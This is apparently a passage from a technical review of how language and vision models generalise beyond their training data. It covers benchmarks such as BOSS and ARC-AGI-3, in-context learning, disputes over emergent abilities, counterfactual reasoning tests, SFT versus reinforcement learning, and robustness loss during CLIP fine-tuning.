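BOSS also compares fine-tuned models with much larger prompted ones. In the table, the fine-tuned model is T5, except for recognising names, where it is DeBERTa, a BERT-like encoder. The prompted model is OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was given a few ID examples in its prompt. The last two rows give F1, a score that penalises both wrong and missing answers, and the others give accuracy. The OOD columns show averages over three datasets.

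| Task | Fine-tuned, ID | Prompted, ID | Fine-tuned, OOD | Prompted, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 84.6 | 57.5 | 73.7 |
| Toxic comments | 88.6 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 68.3 |
| Inference | 89.4 | 71.2 | 45.5 | 53.2 |
| Recognising names | 79.9 | 48.6 | 54.2 | 48.5 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 93.1 | 82.3 | 50.8 | 60.6 |

Yuan and colleagues recommend fine-tuned models for ID data and prompted large models for OOD data. The evidence is stronger for the ID recommendation. They chose the OOD datasets partly because fine-tuned T5 and DeBERTa did badly on them, which biases the comparison against these models. They also acknowledge that some of the test data may have been in the large models' pretraining data, and that only text published after a model's training cut-off is certain to be absent from its training data.

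The 2025 survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* still presents BOSS as a notable attempt at a harder test. The encoders in these experiments date from 2018 to 2020, so their scores are little direct evidence about ModernBERT and other recent designs. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that newer encoders might be more robust in inference and sentiment tasks because they were pretrained on more text, but the experiments stopped at a billion tokens, far fewer than ModernBERT was trained on.

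## In-context learning and emergent abilities in GPT models

Prompted models did comparatively well on the shifted datasets in BOSS, though the benchmark's method for choosing those datasets favoured them. They probably did well partly because they were given the task in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned on a narrow dataset, which Brown and colleagues thought large models might overfit. Prompted models may still have learned shortcuts that are common across the web.

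### A task in the prompt

Brown and colleagues made up several tasks that web text was unlikely to contain. In one of them, a program puts a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, and the model has to recover the word. A short prompt could look like this (the first line is their example, the other two are invented):

```
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
w!i.n/d o.w = window
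t.r a/c!t o.r =
```

GPT-3 continues the text, and the right continuation is "tractor". It recovered 8% of the words when the prompt contained only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with 100 examples. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that the model really learns the task from the prompt. The first example may mostly clarify the instruction, but that can hardly explain the further gain from 100 examples. However, GPT-3 restored fewer than 1% of words spelled backwards, no matter how many examples it had.

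Examples helped large models more than small ones. Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of GPT-3, and the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy generally widened as the models grew. On arithmetic, the two largest models differed enormously:

| Few-shot task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | About half right | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | Under 10% | 80.2% |
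| Three-digit subtraction | Under 10% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition | Under 10% | 25.5% |
| Two-digit multiplication | Under 10% | 29.2% |

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers by searching its training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test, and found only 17. The search covered just two ways of writing a sum, so it could have missed sums written in other ways. But GPT-3 also made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating.

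On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned model scored 89.0. GPT-3 was weakest where it had to compare two sentences. On Word in Context (WiC), which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, while BERT-Large scored 69.6%.

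### Prompting and robustness in question answering

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether prompted models are also more robust. It evaluated over 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 question-answering datasets. SQuAD, whose questions are about Wikipedia articles, was the ID dataset. The other 15 included questions about Amazon reviews, Reddit posts, news, medical articles and school textbooks.

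Models fine-tuned in the usual way followed a single trend between SQuAD scores and average OOD scores. Neither the transformer's design nor its size made much difference to effective robustness, and two training methods intended to increase robustness didn't help. Models that used zero-shot prompts or in-context learning had much higher average OOD scores than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score.

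Their advantage came with lower accuracy on SQuAD. The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher there than the best model using in-context learning, but the two did about equally well on the shifted datasets. As with CLIP, the choice of reference dataset affects the comparison, because the fine-tuned models, unlike the zero-shot models, were trained on SQuAD.

A further experiment supports the idea that narrow training reduces robustness. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-type models on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples, using the same question-and-answer format as in a prompt. With more examples, the models got better on SQuAD, but their effective robustness fell.

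On SearchQA, however, which pairs quiz questions with text from Google searches, most prompted models lost their advantage. Only two large models, GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT, kept it. Liu and colleagues also found no zero-shot advantage in their tests on sentiment and inference. Part of the disagreement may come from Liu and colleagues' baseline, which was models fine-tuned on prompts. Awadalla and colleagues found such models more robust than ordinary fine-tuned models when there were few examples.

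### New tasks of a familiar kind

These results leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from pretraining. Brown and colleagues deliberately defined in-context learning to cover both. Nobody has a list of the tasks in GPT-3's training text, so other researchers trained small transformers on numbers, which let them control every task.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used linear regression. Each sequence contains up to 16 pairs of an input $x_k$, which is a list of eight random numbers, and a target

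$$y_k=w\cdot x_k+\varepsilon_k$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise. The vector $w$ is the task. It stays the same within a sequence, and the transformer has to predict each target from the pairs before it. Raventós and colleagues drew $M$ vectors from a normal distribution, pretrained the model on those tasks only, and then tested it on new vectors from the same distribution.

They compared the model with two ideal methods. The first knows the $M$ pretraining tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

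$$\hat w_{\text{known}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $E_i$ is the total squared error of task $w^{(i)}$ on the examples so far, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The second method is ridge regression, which works for any vector from the normal distribution:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs so far, $y$ lists their targets and $I$ is the identity matrix. In an invented one-dimensional case, suppose the pretraining tasks are lines with slopes 1 and 3, and the examples in the prompt follow a line with slope 5. The first method settles on 3, the closest slope it knows. Ridge regression gets closer and closer to 5 as examples accumulate.

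With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer behaved like the first method, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, and it crossed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, training on more sequences from the same tasks made the model rely more on those tasks. Above it, the same extra training made the model more like ridge regression, and so better at new tasks. This is surprising because the first method would have achieved a lower training loss.

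The task diversity threshold roughly doubled each time the vectors doubled in length, from 8 to 16 to 32 numbers, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially. The model could therefore handle new tasks without having seen a similar one for each during training. Diversity was still necessary, since below the threshold more data from the same tasks worsened performance on new ones.

### New kinds of task

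In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on mixtures of different kinds of function. In one mixture, half the functions were dense linear functions, which use all 20 input numbers, and half were sparse linear functions, which use only two. The model identified the kind of function from the examples in the prompt and predicted about as well as models trained on only that kind. But a model trained only on sparse functions did badly on dense ones, even though both are linear.

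Another model was trained on straight lines and sine waves. It handled each well, but its predictions were erratic on examples from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, unless one dominated. It also failed on waves with frequencies far outside the usual range. Frequencies below 0.01 or above 5 had a probability of less than one in ten million in its training data. It did better on moderately rare frequencies.

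Raventós and colleagues describe their new tasks as "fundamentally new", while Yadlowsky and colleagues find little evidence of generalisation beyond the pretraining data. The two results are compatible because they concern different levels of novelty. In the regression study by Raventós and colleagues, every task was linear and every new vector came from the same distribution as the pretraining vectors. Once the model had trained on 32,768 tasks, it even solved tasks halfway between two known ones, but these were still linear because a mixture of two linear functions is linear. With a mixture of a line and a wave, the model would have had to handle a kind of function absent from its pretraining data.

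It is hard to say which case a new request to a language model resembles. Removing punctuation from a scrambled word may be a new task built from familiar operations, such as copying letters and spelling words. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to repeat their experiment with tokens instead of continuous numbers, but the model barely learned. There is also no agreed way to divide language tasks into kinds.

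### Abilities that appear with size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. GPT-3's arithmetic is an example. On three-digit addition, it scored under 10% with 13 billion parameters and 80.2% with 175 billion.

The model size at which an ability appears can vary. On a different arithmetic test, from the BIG-Bench collection, GPT-3 already scored clearly above zero at 13 billion parameters. Better training data can also lower the size needed.

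After GPT-3 failed on WiC, Brown and colleagues suspected that its left-to-right design was the cause and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance on WiC with a left-to-right design, so it would have been wrong to treat GPT-3's score as a limit of the method.

### Does the scoring create the jump?

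Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that these jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model with $N$ parameters gets each token of an answer right with probability $p(N)$. If its loss per token falls smoothly as a power law, and an answer counts only when all $L$ tokens are right, then

$$p(N)=e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}},\qquad \text{accuracy}(N)\approx p(N)^L$$

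where $c$ is positive and $\alpha$ is negative. The second formula treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit isn't true but consider close enough to reproduce the published curves. For a ten-token answer it gives:

| Probability that a token is right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
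| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Accuracy rises from 11% to 60% between the second and third rows, although the model gets only 15 more tokens right in every 100. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model that answers 0.1% of questions correctly will most likely score zero on a test with 200 questions, as if it had no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs improved steadily with model size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring the exact answer and one giving credit only if the correct option has the highest probability.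 That share would be weaker evidence if these were also the most common rules. More direct evidence comes from LaMDA, another family of Google models, whose jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under a score based on the probabilities of the options.

### Replies to the objection

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance. They argued that this improvement doesn't predict the model size at which accuracy will rise, and that accuracy also jumps on multiple-choice tasks, where the model doesn't have to get every part of a long answer right.

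*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives a stronger reply. It compares models by their pretraining loss instead of their size, using versions saved during training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, accuracy began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain level. The probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the predicted probabilities, also began to improve at such a threshold. Both measures are continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the threshold. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses the resulting definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition allows for a small model to overtake a larger one by training for longer, but it does not by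 itself reveal the threshold for an ability that no model has yet shown.

Some thresholds are real and follow from a model's design. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers. The task is artificial, though, and the result doesn't show that GPT-3's arithmetic has a similar threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. These jumps suggest a reorganisation inside the models, but a change in vocabulary falls short of a new ability.

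*Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested in 2026. Each side is probably right about some tasks. The objection that the suddenness comes from the choice of metric is most convincing for long answers with exact scoring, such as arithmetic, and least convincing where continuous measures also change sharply.

### What this means for testing

Even if all underlying progress were smooth, some of it would seem sudden to users, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Smooth progress would make forecasting easier, but a small error in predicted token accuracy can mean a large error in predicted task accuracy. If developers predict a token accuracy of 0.95 for their next model and are off by 0.02 in either direction, its accuracy on ten-token answers could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language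 Models* (2025) still describes emergent abilities as difficult to predict from smaller models.

Developers can reduce the problem by giving partial credit, recording the probability of the correct answer and using enough questions to detect a success rate well below 1%. These measures help only with abilities the developers thought to test. Wei and colleagues point out that nobody knows the full range of tasks a model can do from a prompt.

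A prompting method can also start to help only above a certain model size. In Wei and colleagues' survey, asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only at around 100 billion parameters. A developer who had tried this on a small model would have dropped it from the test plan and then underestimated the large model. Tests chosen before training can therefore miss a larger model's abilities, so developers need to look for new abilities and try new prompts after training.

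## Reasoning tasks unlike the training data

A language model can get a problem right by working it out or by recalling the same or a very similar problem from its training text. Either can produce a high test score. To tell them apart, researchers change a familiar problem so that the same method gives a different answer.

The sum 46 + 35 is 81 in ordinary arithmetic but 82 in base 9, where a column carries over at nine instead of ten. In the right-hand column, 6 + 5 makes one nine with 2 left over, so the answer ends in 2 and 1 carries over. The left-hand column is then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. A person who understands carrying can do both sums, though perhaps more slowly in base 9. A model that has only memorised two-digit sums will tend to answer 81 even in base 9.

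### Counterfactual tasks

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tests of this kind. They write a task as $y=f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ stands for the conditions people normally take for granted, such as base 10. The tests keep $f$ the same but change $w$.

| Task | Usual conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 |
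| Run or write a program | Python, which numbers the items in a list from 0 | An invented language that numbers them from 1 |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises that mostly fit common sense | Premises that contradict it |
| Place the fingers for a guitar chord | Standard tuning | One or two strings tuned differently |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swapped |

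A wrong answer to a base-9 problem might only mean that the model ignored the instruction to use base 9. Wu and colleagues therefore also asked an easier question about each set of conditions, such as which number follows 8 in base 9 (it is 10).

They tested the 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. GPT-4 usually passed the easier check, but all four models did much worse under the changed conditions. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from near perfect to near zero. Asking the models to think step by step usually helped but didn't close the gap. Even with sixteen worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 was much less accurate in bases 9, 11 and 16 than in base 10.

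Familiarity with the base explains part of the pattern. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. When the numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases, as one would expect if it had memorised some of the base-10 answers.

Still, most scores under the changed conditions were above chance, and models that did better on the usual version of a task mostly did better on the changed one too. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist in these models. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because some of the changed tasks may be inherently harder. For example, base 11 needs an extra digit, and a model asked for a note of a tune in an unusual key might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. But the web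 probably contains some examples of the changed tasks, so the gap could be larger for conditions that are new to the models.

### New numbers in school problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made smaller changes. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates in which a program can replace the names and numbers. They filled each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 questions, then tested 25 models on them.

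The gap between the best and worst set was over 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues consider this a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance alone could produce gaps this large. If a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets are typically about 18 points apart.

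The comparison with the original questions is better evidence. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original 100 questions than on a typical new set, which suggests that some models had seen the originals in training. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. But the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, so it is not a general property of language models.

Longer problems lowered accuracy for every model. In one template, a call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. Adding a rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes lowers the cost to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 lowers it to $18. Accuracy fell faster as more such clauses were added, but people also make more mistakes when a problem has more steps.

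The largest drops came from adding an irrelevant remark to the problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on such problems fell for all the models tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. Showing the models eight worked versions of the same problem without the remark did not generally restore their accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the training data contained many problems in which a similar remark called for subtraction. If so, the models had learned a shortcut, like the word-overlap shortcut that BERT learned from MNLI.

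### Small models trained from scratch

Both studies had to guess what the models had seen in training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues avoided this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) by training their own models on artificial data. They tested whether a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, still works on unfamiliar problems.

The problems apply two kinds of operation to short strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string as well as the answer. The table shows how often everything it wrote was correct.

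| Test problems | Example of training | Example of test | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | Replace letters twice | Replace letters twice | 100% |
| New combination of known operations | Every combination except moving twice | Move twice | 0.01% |
| One operation new | Replace letters twice | Replace letters, then move | 0% |
| Both operations new | Replace letters twice | Move twice | 0% |

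The zeros in the last two rows are little evidence about reasoning. Any learning method would fail there, because a model trained from scratch without the second operation has no way to learn what that operation does. The second row is more informative because the model was trained on both operations. It produced the correct intermediate string every time but almost never the correct answer.

A model trained only on replacing and then moving was tested on moving and then replacing. All its answers were correct, because the order doesn't affect the result, but all its intermediate steps were wrong. The written steps therefore did not reliably show whether the model had followed the instruction.

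Changes in length and format had similar effects. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters so that the output had four. Models trained on problems with one number of steps did badly on problems with a different number. Inserting a stray symbol in the question also lowered accuracy. Adding a tiny share of the missing problems, about 0.015%, to the training data let the models learn a new combination quickly.

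Zhao and colleagues support their interpretation with a bound on the average test loss:

$$R_{\text{test}}(f)\le \hat R_{\text{train}}(f)+2B\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The bound guarantees good results when $\Delta$ is small but does not predict failure when it is large. If every test problem is of a new kind, $\Delta$ is 1 and the middle term alone is $2B$, so the bound allows any score from zero to perfect. The evidence for failure therefore comes entirely from the experiments.

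### Do the results carry over to frontier models?

The pattern held for models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, so increasing size alone to that point did not remove it. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on the letter problems and found similar trends. Pretraining on ordinary text therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will generalise from narrow fine-tuning data. These experiments didn't test the reasoning that the two models had already learned from varied text.

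The main reason to be cautious about extending this result to frontier models is the variety of their training data. The letter models trained on at most a handful of combinations, whereas the transformers in Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments began to solve new tasks only after training on tens of thousands of tasks. A frontier model has trained on a vast number of problem types, and it can also read an explanation of a new operation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting lacks the richness of natural language and that they can't measure how far a test is from the training data of commercial models.

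Some recent results are hard to explain as recall. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. An open problem has no published solution to recall, although a proof can combine many known techniques. The report comes from the model's developer, and solving one hard problem doesn't show that the model can handle every small change to an easy one. But the result does make it implausible that frontier models can only repeat solutions close to those in their training data.

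### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

The training method used after pretraining may also affect how a model handles altered tasks. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example solutions token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) using a card game in which the player must combine four cards to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt includes this rule. With a 2, a 3, a 5 and a king, (10 + 2) × (5 − 3) works under the training rule, but the test rule requires a different solution, such as 13 + 5 + 2 × 3. In a second task,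 following directions through city streets, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

Chu and colleagues first trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with supervised fine-tuning, then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal compute for each. They ran each task with text alone and with images. They also tested visual changes, such as showing the model red cards after training it on black ones.

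| Test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New direction words, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New direction words, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards of the other colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Streets in other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The rows on direction words give accuracy per step. RL improved every score, while SFT lowered every one. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is so steep that the SFT model may simply have kept answering in compass directions. But the gains from RL on new card values were small, and the RL model still failed at least 85% of those games.

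RL also depended on SFT. Without it, the Llama model's answers were too disorganized for the program to score, and RL did not improve the model. After too much SFT, RL could not restore the lost OOD accuracy.

Other researchers have found the same advantage on other tasks. In *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), RL consistently beat SFT at translating legal texts, and the paper cites a study of medical questions in which RL was 8 points more accurate on OOD data. But several papers dispute that SFT is to blame. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) followed models through training on the card game and found that the best overall OOD score came early in SFT. Further SFT lowered the score, and RL then recovered most of the loss.

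Better training examples can also remove the gap between SFT and RL. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin and Zhang (2025) trained on examples with varied instructions and written reasoning steps. SFT matched or surpassed RL on their tests, which included arithmetic with new card values and larger Sokoban puzzles. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy in other domains can fall early in SFT and then recover and improve, so a short experiment may underestimate how well SFT generalizes. Generalization improved with training on checked solutions that had long reasoning and worsened with low-quality solutions.

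RL has another advantage over SFT because it usually involves far more attempts than SFT has examples. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, corrected for this with Qwen models. Giving SFT as many correct solutions as RL had produced greatly improved its generalisation. When they matched the total number of attempts, including failed ones, SFT generalised as well as RL, and a careful mixture of data sources improved its generalisation further.

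The label "SFT memorises" is therefore too broad. Chu and colleagues studied SFT that continued on one narrow rule, and later work suggests that the quantity and variety of examples explain much of the difference. RL may still make that variety easier to get, because the model generates the attempts itself. Using both remains a strong option. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which some methods had seemed to beat SFT followed by RL only because of software bugs. Once the researchers fixed the bugs, SFT followed by RL did best.

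### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on turn-based grid games designed to be unfamiliar. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out by trial and error what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on whether the player succeeds and how few actions it needs. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the benchmark, confirmed that people can solve all of the games.

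When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model was 0.50%, according to the revised version of ARC Prize's paper on it. The Decoder reported that the benchmark's creators took such scores as a sign of how far AI systems were from human adaptability. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness (the program that passes information between the model and the game) and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter.

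On the Standard harness, the model has to write down whatever it wants to remember, and it carries only those notes forward. All developers' models play under these conditions. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for several settings of how much the model reasons:

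| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% compares models under a common interface. The 99.9% isn't comparable, because it reflects extra memory as well as the model and comes from a different reasoning setting than the 62.7%. At the maximum setting, changing only the harness added 36 points. OpenAI found a similar effect in July, when keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Some low scores on the Standard harness may therefore reflect lost memory more than an inability to learn the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* still compares 62.7% with 99.9%.

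Astra also learned efficiently. On the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that language models fail whenever a task leaves their training data. But although the games have new rules, they may not be a new kind of task for Astra. ARC Prize had published 25 of them, and outsiders can't check whether Astra's training included similar ones. ARC Prize also points out that the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

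### Tools, search and feedback

If memory can change a score this much, it makes sense to ask what a whole system can do, rather than the model alone. In their 2026 position paper on agents, Wang and colleagues argue that some inputs are beyond the reach of any adjustment to a model's weights. They define the inputs that a set $\Theta$ of possible weights can handle as

$$\mathcal R_\varepsilon(\Theta)=\{x:\ \exists\,\theta'\in\Theta\ \text{such that}\ \mathbb E[L(f_{\theta'}(x),y)]\le\varepsilon\}$$

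where $L$ is the loss and $\varepsilon$ the largest acceptable average error. If $\Theta$ contains all the weights that developers could reach in practice, the inputs outside this set lie above what the paper calls the parameter coverage ceiling. Wang and colleagues place two kinds of input there. One requires missing facts, such as yesterday's news or the contents of a private document. The other requires exact computation, such as multiplying twenty-digit numbers.

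A system that can search or use a calculator handles every input the model can handle alone, plus any that these resources add. It can therefore never cover less than the model, a statement Wang and colleagues call tautological. The definition allows a system to use its resources perfectly, but a real one can retrieve the wrong document or misuse a tool. Wang and colleagues concede that such errors can accumulate over several steps, but reply that people can inspect a retrieved document or a tool's output more easily than a false statement from a model's memory.

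The argument is convincing for missing facts but weaker for computation, because a model can do long multiplication by writing out the steps. The paper counts splitting a problem into steps as an action outside the model, so part of the limit depends on what one counts as part of the model. The paper reserves the word "agentic" for systems that diagnose why an input is unfamiliar, choose between several responses, act through outside resources and check the result, which excludes a chatbot that always searches before it answers.

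The paper reports no new experiments, but other work has measured some of these ingredients. In the card game, Chu and colleagues varied how many times the model could revise its answer after a program checked it. With the same computing budget, RL raised OOD success by 0.5 points when there was one check and by 6 points when there were ten. ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with moving guards, Astra built a program to find routes, added the rules for combat and patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened. A small open model that also plays the games by writing and running Python won ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026).

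These examples show that the same weights can achieve more with memory and feedback, but they test only part of the argument for agents. The Provider Adapter preserves reasoning the model has already produced and adds no outside facts, so the higher scores show that the weights could do more than the Standard harness revealed. The games and the card checker also give quick feedback on whether an attempt worked. A doctor asking about a new drug may get no such feedback. None of these experiments measured whether a system can recognise that a question is unfamiliar and choose the right remedy.

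## How fine-tuning loses robustness and how to keep it

Adapting a pretrained model to one dataset usually makes it more accurate on that dataset and often makes it less robust elsewhere. For example, the linear classifier that CLIP's developers trained with ImageNet's labels gained 9.2 points on ImageNet but did slightly worse on average under natural shifts. Its accuracy rose by almost 6 points on ImageNetV2, the test set most like ImageNet, but fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. It hardly changed on the two video sets.

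The developers also trained classifiers on 1 to 128 examples per class. These were more robust than ordinary ImageNet models, but the advantage shrank as examples were added. Zero-shot CLIP was more robust than a few-shot classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy.

Training a linear classifier leaves CLIP's encoder unchanged. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment and also fine-tuned the whole image encoder.

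| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 69.1% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
| Linear classifier | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 58.7% | 67.2% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| Whole encoder fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 68.6% |

Fine-tuning the encoder added only 1 point on ImageNet compared with the linear classifier, and cost another 4 points on the shifted sets.

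How much robustness a model loses in fine-tuning depends on settings that developers rarely check for this effect. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model at two learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. The two runs differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. A developer who tests only on data like the fine-tuning data therefore can't tell which run has lost its robustness.

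### Robustness during fine-tuning

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Most of their models were BiT networks, some pretrained on Google's collection of 300 million labelled images. Effective robustness rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNetV2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Models trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any point.

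In these runs, OOD accuracy kept rising, but more slowly than the baseline. Suppose a model goes from 70% to 80% on ImageNet while its ImageNetV2 accuracy goes from 61% to 69%. The baseline that Andreassen and colleagues fitted gives about 57% and 69% at those two levels, so the model's effective robustness falls from about 4 points to zero even though its OOD accuracy rises by 8 points. By contrast, fine-tuned CLIP's accuracy fell on most of the shifted sets.

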